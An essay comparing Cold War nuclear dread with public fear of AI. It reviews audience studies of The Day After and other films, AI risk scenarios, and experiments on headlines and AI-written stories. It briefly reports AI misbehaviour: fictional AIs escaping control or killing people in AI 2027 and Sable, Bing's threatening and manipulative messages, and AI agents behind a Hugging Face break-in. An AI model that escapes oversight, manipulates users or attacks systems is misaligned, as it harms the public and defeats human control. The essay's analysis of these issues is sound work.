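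*'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) describes a film with almost no politics in it. A farming family prepares for a daughter's wedding while the news from Germany gets worse, and then the missiles arrive. The bridegroom burns to death on his way home, and the bride later dies of radiation sickness. Officials advise her father to scrape the poisoned topsoil off his fields and plant again, and squatters kill him a few days later. In the last scene, a dying doctor weeps in the ruins of his house while a stranger comforts him. The Defense Department had insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for the war. The film-makers did without its help, so viewers were not told whom to blame.

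About 100 million people watched ABC's nuclear war film *The Day After*, in 46 percent of American homes with a television. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt by both sides to new weapons, held viewing parties, and one of them said ABC was "doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue". William Rusher, the publisher of the conservative *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Doctors who opposed nuclear weapons kept the next day free for distraught viewers, and volunteers staffed telephone hotlines, which received few calls.

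### Upset for three days

The film did upset people. In *War of the Worlds Revisited*, Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987) gave standard mood questionnaires to 37 viewers just before and after they watched it. Average anxiety rose from 41 to 55 on a scale that runs from 20 to 80. Nineteen of them filled in the questionnaires again three days later.

| Average score (19 people) | Before | Just after | Three days later |
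|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (20 to 80) | 43.8 | 55.5 | 42.2 |
| Depression | 15.9 | 20.1 | 14.8 |
| Hostility | 9.3 | 13.2 | 10.5 |

The changes in this small group are not statistically significant, although the immediate rise was clear among all the viewers. Nobody knows why the other eighteen didn't return the last form. Perhaps they were the most upset, or perhaps they had lost interest. (One man had already left the study after writing "drained" on his questionnaire.)

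In an earlier experiment, a film about accidents in a woodworking shop had raised students' anxiety by about as much on the same scale. Daniel and colleagues suggest that viewers may have defended themselves emotionally against the thought of a catastrophe as vast as nuclear war, or that workshop accidents seemed more likely to happen to them.

Thinking about the film may have frightened people more than watching it. Researchers who questioned parents the following night found that older children had been more upset than younger ones, which would make sense if the idea of nuclear war upset them more than the special effects did. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) quotes a 16-year-old who told the *New York Times* that the film "wasn't as scary as thinking about it all afterwards".

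### What the film changed

Dozens of researchers studied the broadcast, and Fiske reviewed their work in 1986. The clearest effect was that people thought about nuclear war more often after the broadcast, but this faded within several weeks. People who hadn't watched also thought about it more, which suggests that the weeks of publicity mattered more than the film itself.

In a 1985 study that Fiske covers, Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that people thought about nuclear war more if they had read newspaper articles about it or discussed it with others. Some viewers, especially those with less education, were more worried afterwards, and viewers also became more pessimistic about whether there would be enough food, shelter and medical care after an attack. Other researchers found that the emotional effect lasted at least a couple of weeks, longer than the three days in Daniel's small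 group.

Opinions about policy hardly changed. On the evening of the broadcast, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned 510 people across the country before the film and 418 after it. Views on armaments and nuclear war were much the same in both groups. Unexpectedly, the film seemed to help President Reagan, as people rallied behind their leader. With samples of this size, the researchers could easily have missed a shift of five or six percentage points, but campaigners had hoped for a much larger one. About a dozen other studies in Fiske's review also found no effect on policy views, some of them months later. One reason is that most Americans already supported a freeze by both sides, so few people were left to persuade.

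The film did have an effect, however. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed people at home two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They called the reaction "depressive". People thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, had less wish to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent one. But they were also more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had seen the film.

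Fiske had concluded that the film barely affected people's sense of political influence or their estimates of how likely a war was. Schofield and Pavelchak reported changes in both. They followed the same people over time, which makes small changes easier to detect. But many of the changes appeared in viewers and non-viewers alike, so the cause is hard to identify. Three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in Geneva, which alone could have made people feel gloomy and powerless.

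The film also suggested nothing viewers could do. In the live discussion after it, the presenter Ted Koppel asked Secretary of State George Shultz what American citizens could do. Shultz suggested that they support the president's policies. Koppel asked again and got no answer. Three weeks earlier, the astronomer Carl Sagan had told millions of magazine readers that a nuclear war could darken and freeze the planet, and had suggested that they write letters to Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Powell finds this solution strikingly small for the size of the problem.

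In Fiske's view, opinions stayed the same because salience strengthens whatever reaction a person already has. A television news programme followed two families who had demonstrated on opposite sides of the nuclear debate. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called the film propaganda meant to make Americans disarm. The Bartons, who wanted a freeze, called it a slap in the face for complacent people. Both families thought the film argued against deterrence, and both came away surer of their original views.

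### One viewer at Camp David

An average can hide an effect on a single important viewer. Reagan watched the film at Camp David about a month before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, connects his reaction with what historians call the "Reagan Reversal", his turn from confrontation with Moscow towards negotiation, and thinks the film made the world safer for a while.

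Overpeck found no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan still sent new missiles to Europe and continued research into a shield against Soviet ones. In the diary entry, which Mental Floss quotes at length, he goes on to write that America must do all it can "to have a deterrent". At least at first, he reacted much like the Levys and the Bartons. His later turn had several other possible causes, including a NATO exercise that month which the Soviet military nearly mistook for a real attack, and a new Soviet leader in 1985. The film may still have contributed to that turn, even though it failed to move the public.

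### A quiet household and a doomsday machine

Earlier films had frightened people about nuclear war while showing much less destruction. In Stanley Kramer's *On the Beach* (1959), from Nevil Shute's novel, the war is already over and the northern hemisphere is dead. Fallout is drifting south towards Melbourne, where a young naval officer and his wife look after their baby, see friends and decide when to take the suicide pills that the government has handed out. Nobody has burns and the household looks normal, but the audience knows how many months it has left.

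Stanley Kubrick planned a serious thriller about accidental war, but he kept finding details that struck him as absurd, so he made the satire *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) instead. A deranged general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union, and everyone else tries to call them back by following procedures that don't work. The Soviets turn out to have built a doomsday machine that will automatically destroy all life if anyone attacks them, and nobody can switch it off. Kubrick pays hardly any attention to victims. He makes the audience laugh at the people in charge and then notice that real leaders are like them.

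The fallout in *On the Beach* and the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* suit AI better than the firestorm in *The Day After* does. The fallout is invisible to people in Melbourne, which makes it a good model for a danger that spreads while daily life carries on, and the doomsday machine is already a story about losing control of a machine. It is less clear how much either film frightened its audience. Overpeck points out that scholars have mostly studied what nuclear films say and assumed that audiences responded accordingly. Critics do the same with films about AI.

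### Scenarios, a bestseller and a documentary

In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who had campaigned against the harms of social media, gave a talk about AI called *The A.I. Dilemma*, using *The Day After* as a model. They told their audience about the broadcast, played part of Koppel's discussion with Sagan, Henry Kissinger and others, and proposed a similar televised debate with the heads of the AI companies. They were more interested in a whole country talking about one danger on one evening than in the film's special effects. The research supports this emphasis, because even people who missed the film thought more about nuclear war. It gives them less reason to expect such an evening to change anyone's opinion about policy.

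Since then, several writers and film-makers have tried to make loss of control concrete. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published online in April 2025, follows an invented company called OpenBrain almost month by month as its AI agents take over its research. Readers can choose between two endings. In one, the company races ahead and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and humans keep control of the AI, but very few people hold most of the power.

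Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares interrupt the argument of their bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) with a story about a fictional AI, Sable, that escapes its makers. They present its route to power as one of many possible, but they are confident about the ending, much as someone playing chess against a far stronger opponent can expect to lose without knowing how.

In the cinema, *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) had a much larger audience than either. Its villain is an AI that takes over the world's nuclear arsenals, so the catastrophe it threatens is nuclear war, as in the *Terminator* films. *The AI Doc* (2026) is closer to *On the Beach*. Daniel Roher, one of its directors, is about to become a father, and he asks researchers and company heads what sort of world his child will live in.

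Nobody seems to have measured how any of these works affected its audience, either by questioning people before and after or by comparing them with similar people who hadn't read or watched it. Sales and reviews are a poor substitute, since people who buy a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably worried already. YouGov found that concern about human extinction by AI rose between March and June 2025. *AI 2027* appeared in April, but most Americans had probably never heard of it, so the timing is weak evidence that it caused the rise.

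No work about AI has had an audience like the one ABC had for *The Day After* in 1983. Most Americans then had a few channels to choose from, and in the following days people could assume that their colleagues had seen the film or at least read about it. People now watch documentaries at different times on different services, or don't come across them at all. If much of the effect in 1983 came from everyone discussing the film at the same time, an equally frightening film today would probably have less effect.

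### Headlines about extinction

The closest experimental evidence on AI comes from news headlines, a much shorter form. In a University of Zurich study published in PNAS in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger to humanity, while others read about its present harms, such as bias, or about its benefits.

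Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. They found no sign of this. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This also counts against the idea of a "finite pool of worry", at least for two worries about the same technology.

Reading a few headlines is enough to raise stated concern about an AI catastrophe. But the participants answered straight after reading, and they said how concerned they were rather than how frightened they felt. *The Day After* made nuclear war more salient to viewers, but this effect faded within weeks, even though they had watched for two hours and then heard the subject widely discussed.

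### Writing oneself into the future

While a film shows what might happen to somebody in Kansas, researchers have recently used AI to write stories about what might happen to the reader. They hope to reduce psychological distance, the sense that something is far away in time or place, unlikely, or a problem for other kinds of people.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a public risk affects them. The system writes an opening based on their answers. People continue the story in their own words, and whenever they pause, the system suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore. They ignored most of the suggestions. The AI contributed mainly physical details, such as streets and kitchens, while people wrote most of what the narrator thought and felt.

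One experiment had 1,007 American participants. Those who used the system on the main topic spent about six minutes writing about a fourteen-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. In the other experiment, which had 894 participants, the equivalent group wrote about a day when a cyberattack knocked out satellites. For comparison, some participants read an expert's story on the same topic, and others used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

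| Effect of the As-If Machine | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading a story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with irrelevant writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Policy views, compared with reading a story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Policy views, compared with irrelevant writing | +0.10 (could be chance) | +0.67 |

Both risks came to feel closer by almost the same amount. A gain of 0.80 means the average person who wrote about the wait for a specialist felt closer to the issue than about 79 percent of those who wrote about something irrelevant. Opinions changed a good deal on satellites but hardly at all on science funding.

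Ashkinaze and colleagues think the reason is that people had already made up their minds about science funding. The news had covered it about thirty times as much as satellite security, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in people's views on it. That is plausible, but the researchers also measured opinion with different questions in the two experiments. They asked those questions immediately after the writing, so nobody knows whether the participants still worried about satellites a month later.

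The trial of climate letters was less encouraging. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 1,654 American parents. Some read a dry report on two possible climates in 2050, one after strong action and one after little. Others read about the same two futures in an AI-written letter, written as if by a stranger in 2050 or by their own child in that year, whose name and age they had supplied.

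Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050. Neither changed their support for climate policy, which differed from the report group's by at most 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. Slightly more letter readers gave a fifty-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, but the difference could be chance. A letter from one's own child worked no better than a letter from a stranger. The analysis included only parents who had opened both futures, which more parents did in the report group than in either letter group. If the parents who gave up were the least interested, this should have made the letters look more effective than they were.

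### Why feeling closer may not change a mind

The numbers from the As-If Machine help to explain why a change in feeling so often gets lost on the way to an opinion. If people who feel closer to a risk also support more action on it, the expected change in opinion is roughly

change in opinion = change in closeness × weight of closeness in the opinion.

For satellites the weight was 0.62, so a gain of 0.38 in closeness should move opinion by about 0.24. For science funding the weight was only 0.41, which gives about 0.15. Even when a story works, then, a good part of its effect disappears at the second step. (The weights come from correlations, so they may overstate what closeness does.)

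The weight is below 1 because an opinion about policy depends on other things too. Someone who can vividly imagine a day without satellites still has to believe that the proposed policy would prevent it, that it is worth the money, and that the people proposing it are honest. Some participants complained that their story described the disruption without explaining how any policy could have stopped it. Others said they had become absorbed in their own predicament and forgotten about science funding in general.

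Distance may also not be the obstacle. Powdthavee and colleagues cite research by Anne van Valkengoed and others, who argue that most people already see climate change as real and immediate. If they are right, letters can do little to make it feel closer. In the letters trial, support for climate policy was most closely associated with fear and the motivation to act, and the letters barely changed either. Parents felt for people in 2050, as Hersey's readers had felt for the people of Hiroshima, but the parents did not become more afraid themselves.

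A simulation about losing control of AI would probably share features with both topics in the As-If Machine experiments. AI agents, like satellites, do work that most people never notice. Many participants were surprised by how much they relied on satellites, for card payments for instance, and somebody who wrote about a day when a hospital's AI agents stopped obeying its staff might be similarly surprised. But opinions about AI were probably more settled than opinions about satellites. By the autumn of 2026 AI was constantly in the news, and liberals and conservatives had begun to differ over the danger of extinction. Large majorities also already favoured safety standards, so a simulation would have more room to change how often people think about the danger than what they want done about it.

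### Vivid stories and honest odds

One ethical objection is that a story can make a danger frightening without giving any reason to think it likely. People respond to a vivid outcome with little regard for its odds, so a skilled film-maker could make them dread almost anything, including things that will never happen. In 1987 an editor at the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank in Washington, recalled calling *The Day After* "nuclear pornography" and arguing that a politics of fear leads to a politics of hate. *The Apocalypse Will Be Televised*, a thesis on nuclear television in the 1980s, objects that the networks mixed fact with fiction and probably confused viewers.

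Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely but often more convincing. Suppose a story about AI has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would break off. The second group gave the higher estimate, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

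But details can also put people off. The fourteen-month wait helped some users of the As-If Machine imagine the effect of funding cuts, while others refused to believe it. One participant found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A scenario with dates runs the same risk, because readers may reject the whole argument if a date passes without the predicted event. *AI 2027* had this problem from the start, because its team thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the most dramatic events but gave better than even odds that they would come later.

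Defenders of vivid fiction can answer that people need to know how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, and that statistics convey severity poorly. If someone's picture of nuclear war is too mild, a film that corrects it makes them better informed, even if it also frightens them. Some people's picture may well have been too mild in 1983. A Defense Department official had told a journalist that people could survive by digging holes and covering them with doors and earth, and that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it". That account was also a story, and a less accurate one than ABC's film. Yudkowsky and Soares could add that an outcome can be likely even when one particular route to it is unlikely, if many other routes lead there. That is logically correct, but they would still have to show that the other routes exist, and they can't do that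 with the story of Sable.

The answer holds for severity, but it doesn't excuse a storyteller who lets the audience mistake a possible ending for a probable one. Ashkinaze and colleagues told participants the general scenario before they started writing, though they admit that others could use the same system without doing this. A writer can also state the odds or, like the *AI 2027* team, offer a better ending alongside the bad one. Even offering both endings may not be neutral. In the climate trial, everyone read about a good future and a bad one, and parents who read them as letters thought the good future less likely than parents who read the dry report did.

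## Which Cold War reactions carry over to AI, and which do not?

A Cold War reaction is likely to recur with AI only if its causes are present again. The table lists a judgement on each of the main reactions. Judgements based on only one or two episodes are shaky.

| Cold War pattern | What it depended on | Does AI have it? | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear jumps after an event | A sudden event that people hear about | Partly, since most people miss the incidents | Will recur (fairly high) |
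| Fear fades after an agreement | A treaty that ended the harm people noticed | No | Will fade anyway, perhaps for less long (moderate) |
| People accept the danger and live as before | Little that one person can do, and a normal daily life | Yes | Already happening (high) |
| Insiders warn the public | Inside knowledge and public trust | Knowledge yes, trust only partly | Recurs in a weaker form (moderate) |
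| Fear becomes support for winning the race | A hostile rival, and faith that more of the technology protects | A rival yes, the faith not yet | Not so far, but could change fast (low) |
| Cultural works keep attention alive | A shared audience and fresh events to draw on | Only partly | Weak effect (moderate) |

### After the event and after the treaty

The war in Korea, the fallout from Bikini and the missiles in Cuba all made front pages and alarmed Americans. An AI incident can also alarm people who hear about it, as the Hugging Face break-in alarmed the focus groups that Engagious questioned.

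Worry about AI could fade without any government acting on it, as Italian searches for "nuclear war" did in 2022.

The long lull in public fear after 1963 may be harder to repeat with AI. Vietnam was probably its main cause, but the test ban treaty helped, because it dealt with the fallout that parents had noticed, and other countries could detect above-ground tests. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, explain why an agreement on AI would be more complicated. Governments build nuclear weapons, whereas in 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. A nuclear power station can run without making bomb-grade fuel, but the same AI system might help a chemist design a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent. A treaty is possible, because advanced chips are the closest thing to enriched uranium and the United States and China control more than two thirds of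 the world's supply of computing power, but the public would find it harder to see that it was working.

Fear was also slow to help produce a treaty. The test ban came eighteen years after Hiroshima and nine years after the Bikini test. Historians dispute how much public fear contributed. Lawrence Wittner gives the protest movement much of the credit, while Marc Trachtenberg treats the treaty mainly as part of a settlement over whether West Germany would get nuclear weapons. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had also frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev themselves. If the protesters did matter, and a movement against advanced AI that began in 2026 also took nine years, it would succeed in about 2035. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for the arrival of such AI ranged from 2028 to 2032.

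### When the head is convinced first

In the novel *On the Beach*, a young naval officer spends an afternoon looking for bicycle wheels. He knows that the fallout is coming, but he has nothing more useful to do. People who worry about AI can act, but what one person can do seems small, and they use the technology itself in their everyday tasks. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes people who read a researcher's warning about human extinction and ask a chatbot to draft an email within the hour. The blog cites an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53 percent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent that it would slip out of human control. In the same poll, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

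The philosopher Joe Carlsmith found nuclear war easier to picture than an AI catastrophe, even though he worked on AI risk for a living. When he thought of nuclear war, he pictured flames, charred cities and starvation, but when he thought of AI, he pictured "um … nano-bots?" (Carlsmith, 2023, *Predictable updating about AI risk*). He once asked a colleague how to imagine AI killing everyone, and the colleague suggested "whirling knives". He later became more frightened when he tried one of the new language models of 2023, although he had expected models to improve about that fast.

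That bothered him. If he knew in advance that he would be more frightened on meeting a better system, he should have been more worried already. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that a future model will be alarmingly clever. On meeting such a model, they would put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent, and otherwise at 10 percent. Their estimate today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

But while the clever model is still only an idea to them, they might imagine putting the chance at 20 percent instead of 50. That gives 18 percent, so their own fear will surprise them later.

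Carlsmith found this mistake in his own published work. In 2021 he estimated a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 percent chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then. Together these implied only about an 8 percent chance of disaster if the systems arrived. When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more scared than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

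His general rule is that people should give at most a 1 in *x* chance that their estimate will one day be *x* times as high. For example, a sceptic whose estimate is 1 percent should give at most a 50 percent chance that it will ever reach 2 percent.

A person can still expect to become somewhat more worried without having made a mistake. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. A boat is drifting down a river that has an 80 percent chance of ending in a waterfall, and one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the passengers' risk of death is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The passengers will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and their risk will then rise to 10 percent. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably harmless can similarly expect a small rise in worry, but not a leap to 50 percent.

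One objection is that fear felt close to a danger may be less reliable than a judgement made from a distance. People with a flying phobia know they will think a crash more likely once they are on board, and they should ignore that change. Carlsmith says that whether to trust the later fear is a judgement call. He usually trusts his later self, who will have seen more, and accepts that he must also listen if that self is less afraid. He also thinks that not feeling afraid is sometimes a sign that the argument for the danger is wrong.

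His advice helps people whose estimates are too low because the danger feels remote. It does less for the quarter of American voters who already called extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two issues. They lacked dread, or a reason to act on it, and it isn't obvious that they should try to feel it. A contributor to the discussion of *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* says that some people do better to act on a belief without trying to feel it, and another knows people whose mental health suffered badly from pessimism about AI.

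Even using advanced AI may not make it as easy to dread as the bomb, because people get used to it. Carlsmith remarks that when a long-feared ability arrives, he is sitting in the same flat with the same bad back, and the ability seems too ordinary to be what he was afraid of. Most people had no time to get used to the bomb, because they learned on the same day that it existed and that it had destroyed a city.

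### Smoke without an alarm

People may also hold back because they don't want to look foolish, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He starts from an experiment, published in 1968, in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time. If students in groups of three had each decided independently, at least one would have reported it in about 98 percent of groups. Instead, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10 percent of the time.

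Each student glanced at the others to see whether this was an emergency, and saw people trying to look calm. Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave the building anyway because everyone has heard the alarm and nobody will laugh at them for leaving.

He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would come without an alarm of this kind. Even the people closest to an invention often fail to predict it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. People could dispute any sign of AGI short of the finished machine, so those waiting for an undeniable sign would wait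 too long.

Much of this has held up. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists feats that people once proposed as the warning sign for AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, making art and driving cars. AI has now done all of them, and none led people to agree that AGI was close.

Yudkowsky was less accurate about the social side. He expected the heads of leading AI groups to keep ridiculing fears of extinction until almost the end, but in September 2026 The Express Tribune reported that several of them were asking for slower development. By the end of that month, anyone who followed the news could learn from the Quinnipiac University Poll that most Americans were concerned about human survival. Such a poll works a little like an alarm, because people can see from it that others are worried too. If embarrassment was the main obstacle, people should now find it easier to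 act. If they still do very little a year from now, the better explanation will be that they see nothing useful to do.

### The salesman's warning

The executives who warn about AI also sell it, whereas the atomic scientists of 1945 weren't selling bombs and could point to two ruined cities. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics said that industry leaders were exaggerating the threat to seem both all-powerful and responsible. Columbia Journalism Review quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who thought "the AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias.

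Readers can reasonably suspect that AI companies' warnings are advertising, but that doesn't show the warnings are false. Telling customers that a product may kill them is a risky way to advertise, and it invites regulation. Researchers who resign to speak out, such as Jacob Coxon, are harder to dismiss because they give up a salary. They resemble Rabinowitch and Urey more than their former employers do. But trust alone did not get the atomic scientists the international authority over atomic energy that they wanted.

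### Would a warning shot help?

Some people who worry about AI think an early, serious accident would improve humanity's chances. They argue that Hiroshima showed Cold War leaders what one bomb does to a city, which made them less willing to use thousands. This is plausible but can't be tested, and the same leaders built tens of thousands of warheads knowing what had happened there.

*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that governments are bad at acting on forecasts and better at reacting to events, so an incident lets campaigners ask them to respond to a failure that everyone has seen. Klyman and Piliero likewise call nuclear governance a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although they hope AI governance won't need a similar disaster.

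A common argument is that small disasters teach people that disasters are recoverable. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, produced threats and manipulative messages. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* complains that people came to find these episodes adorable, and then took them as proof that the worriers were wrong. The post itself argues that an event works as a warning only for people who already have some idea of what it would mean.

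Yudkowsky and Soares are just as doubtful in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the companion website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is COVID-19. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about leaks from laboratories that make viruses more dangerous. The pandemic killed millions of people, and scientists could not rule out a leak as its cause, yet by August 2025 there was still no global ban on the riskiest experiments. A shock can also push governments in an unexpected direction. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government had prepared for one.

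*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 analysis, lists eight conditions for a warning shot. The event has to be likely to happen, early enough to allow a response, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People have to attribute it to AI, and it has to turn them against further development. Somebody also has to have a suitable policy ready.

Even if an event had an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, independently of the others, it would have only a 17 percent chance (0.8⁸) of meeting them all. This understates the odds, because the conditions aren't independent (sudden events tend to be visceral) and there may be several events. With five such events, the chance that at least one meets all eight conditions would be about 60 percent, though each event would make the next less surprising.

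Each of the most likely AI disasters lacks something needed to provoke the dread that nuclear weapons did. A pandemic that someone designed with AI would be horrifying, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and companies would offer better AI as the cure. AI's role in a cyberattack would be easier to trace. The analysis compares two earlier cyberattacks that did not involve AI. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside the security world remembers it. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They damaged nothing physical, but the company shut the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House stepped in. The Hugging Face break-in was more like the Ukrainian attack. It was technically remarkable and clearly the work of AI, but it did not disrupt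 most people's daily lives.

*Warning shots*, a post written after the break-in, disputes that a disaster is needed before politicians will act. It argues that politicians can usually wait for other people to die, but that a single AI incident could kill the politicians too, so they will act once they understand this. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one, but this example is awkward for the argument because they responded by building the bomb. One reader replied that most people's beliefs are emotional and change only in response to something visceral, which could be an invented scenario or a video game.

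A warning shot would very probably raise fear for some weeks or months. Whether it also reduced the danger would depend on whom people blamed and what plans officials had already prepared.

### When fear favours the race

In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Five months later, President Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. Fear of a weapon can easily increase demand for it when an enemy also has it.

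Advanced AI could follow the same course. If a hostile state used AI to attack power stations, *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* predicts that people would direct their anger at that state and have little energy left to think about the technology. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had used its model Claude for hacking, it argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. Ukraine credits ground robots with cutting its casualties by up to 30 percent, and a public that sees robots destroyed in place of soldiers being killed will want more of them.

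The AI race may also be harder to stop than the nuclear one. A country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from another thousand warheads. Klyman and Piliero list AI as a technology whose advantages don't level off, so the two sides may never both feel they have enough.

CBS News found in September 2026 that Americans still wanted to slow AI down. But no rival had yet given them a shock like the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

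### Satire, testimony and a clock

Films and books contributed less to nuclear dread than their reputation suggests, since even *The Day After* held people's attention for only a few weeks. But they arguably gave people something particular to be angry about. *Dr. Strangelove* has a general who thinks fluoridated water is a communist plot. Svetlana Alexievich spent years recording people who lived through the Chernobyl accident. Her witnesses, including a woman who watched her husband die of radiation sickness, describe who looked away and who lied.

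On this view, fear is politically useful only when it is directed at a decision, such as waiving an audit or skipping a product's safety review. Campaigners against fallout, for example, asked governments to stop a specific practice. No one has yet collected testimony about AI as Svetlana Alexievich did about Chernobyl. California's suit against OpenAI may serve some of the same purpose if a trial makes public who knew what.

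A symbol can also stay in use after the feeling it stands for has faded. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock at seven minutes to midnight in 1947. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the clock stood at twelve minutes in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and at 85 seconds in 2026, partly because of fears about AI in nuclear decisions. The clock was about eight times closer to midnight in 2026 than in 1963, but few people were eight times as frightened.

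### Airliners

Commercial flying has become extremely safe without the help of novels or protest movements. After a series of crashes in the 1970s, the industry let pilots report their own mistakes without punishment, studied how crews talk to each other in an emergency, and trained them accordingly. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, American investigators examine every crash in such detail that fatal accidents now happen less than once in twenty million flight hours. Perhaps good engineers would do more than public fear to make AI safe.

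Aviation has always caused some dread, and many passengers are terrified of flying. After several crashes in early 2025, an AP-NORC poll found that 64 percent of Americans called flying safe, down from 71 percent a year earlier. This fear gave airlines a commercial reason to be careful, because frightened passengers can stay at home. Declining to use AI, however, would not protect anyone from a loss of control over it.

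Engineers also need to understand their failures. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced it to probable causes, including damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and rebuilt the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI system misbehaves, its makers can't find a comparably specific cause, so they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. This overstates the contrast a little, since outside investigators reconstructed much of what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and why. That incident was a near miss of the kind aviation learns from. But aviation also learned from hundreds of fatal crashes, which it could do because the rest of the world survived each one.

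Safety work inside the companies could therefore reduce ordinary accidents even if the public is not very afraid. It is less likely to be enough when safety conflicts with a company's interest in releasing first, because then someone outside the company has to insist on safety.

### Is nuclear war the wrong comparison?

In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack liken AI to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities disrupts the climate and then harvests and trade. They see AI's harm as a similar cascade through systems that people depend on, one that has already begun with disinformation and polarisation. They warn that picturing AI as a sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

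Radiation sickness also suggests that people can dread a danger that is unseen and delayed. In the days after the bombing of Hiroshima, people with no visible injuries began to bleed from the gums and lose their hair, and doctors had no name for the illness. Survivors searched their skin for purple spots. The illness frightened people for much longer than the blast did.

Disinformation and radiation sickness are both closer to a gradual loss of control than a mushroom cloud is. But disinformation is mostly a harm that people do to each other with AI, and a government could fix it and still lose control of its AI systems. The comparison with radiation sickness is also imperfect because the illness, though mysterious, showed in people's bodies within weeks.

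Ben Landau-Taylor raises a more basic doubt in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which places AI at the end of a series of predicted technological catastrophes that never came. The series begins after the First World War, when politicians expected bombers to wipe out civilisation, and continues with nuclear explosions, worldwide fallout, overpopulation, the exhaustion of raw materials, nuclear winter and global warming. In each case, he argues, careful thinkers described something possible in principle, popularisers presented it as imminent, and the public waited twenty or thirty years before losing interest, with hardly anyone announcing that the danger had passed.

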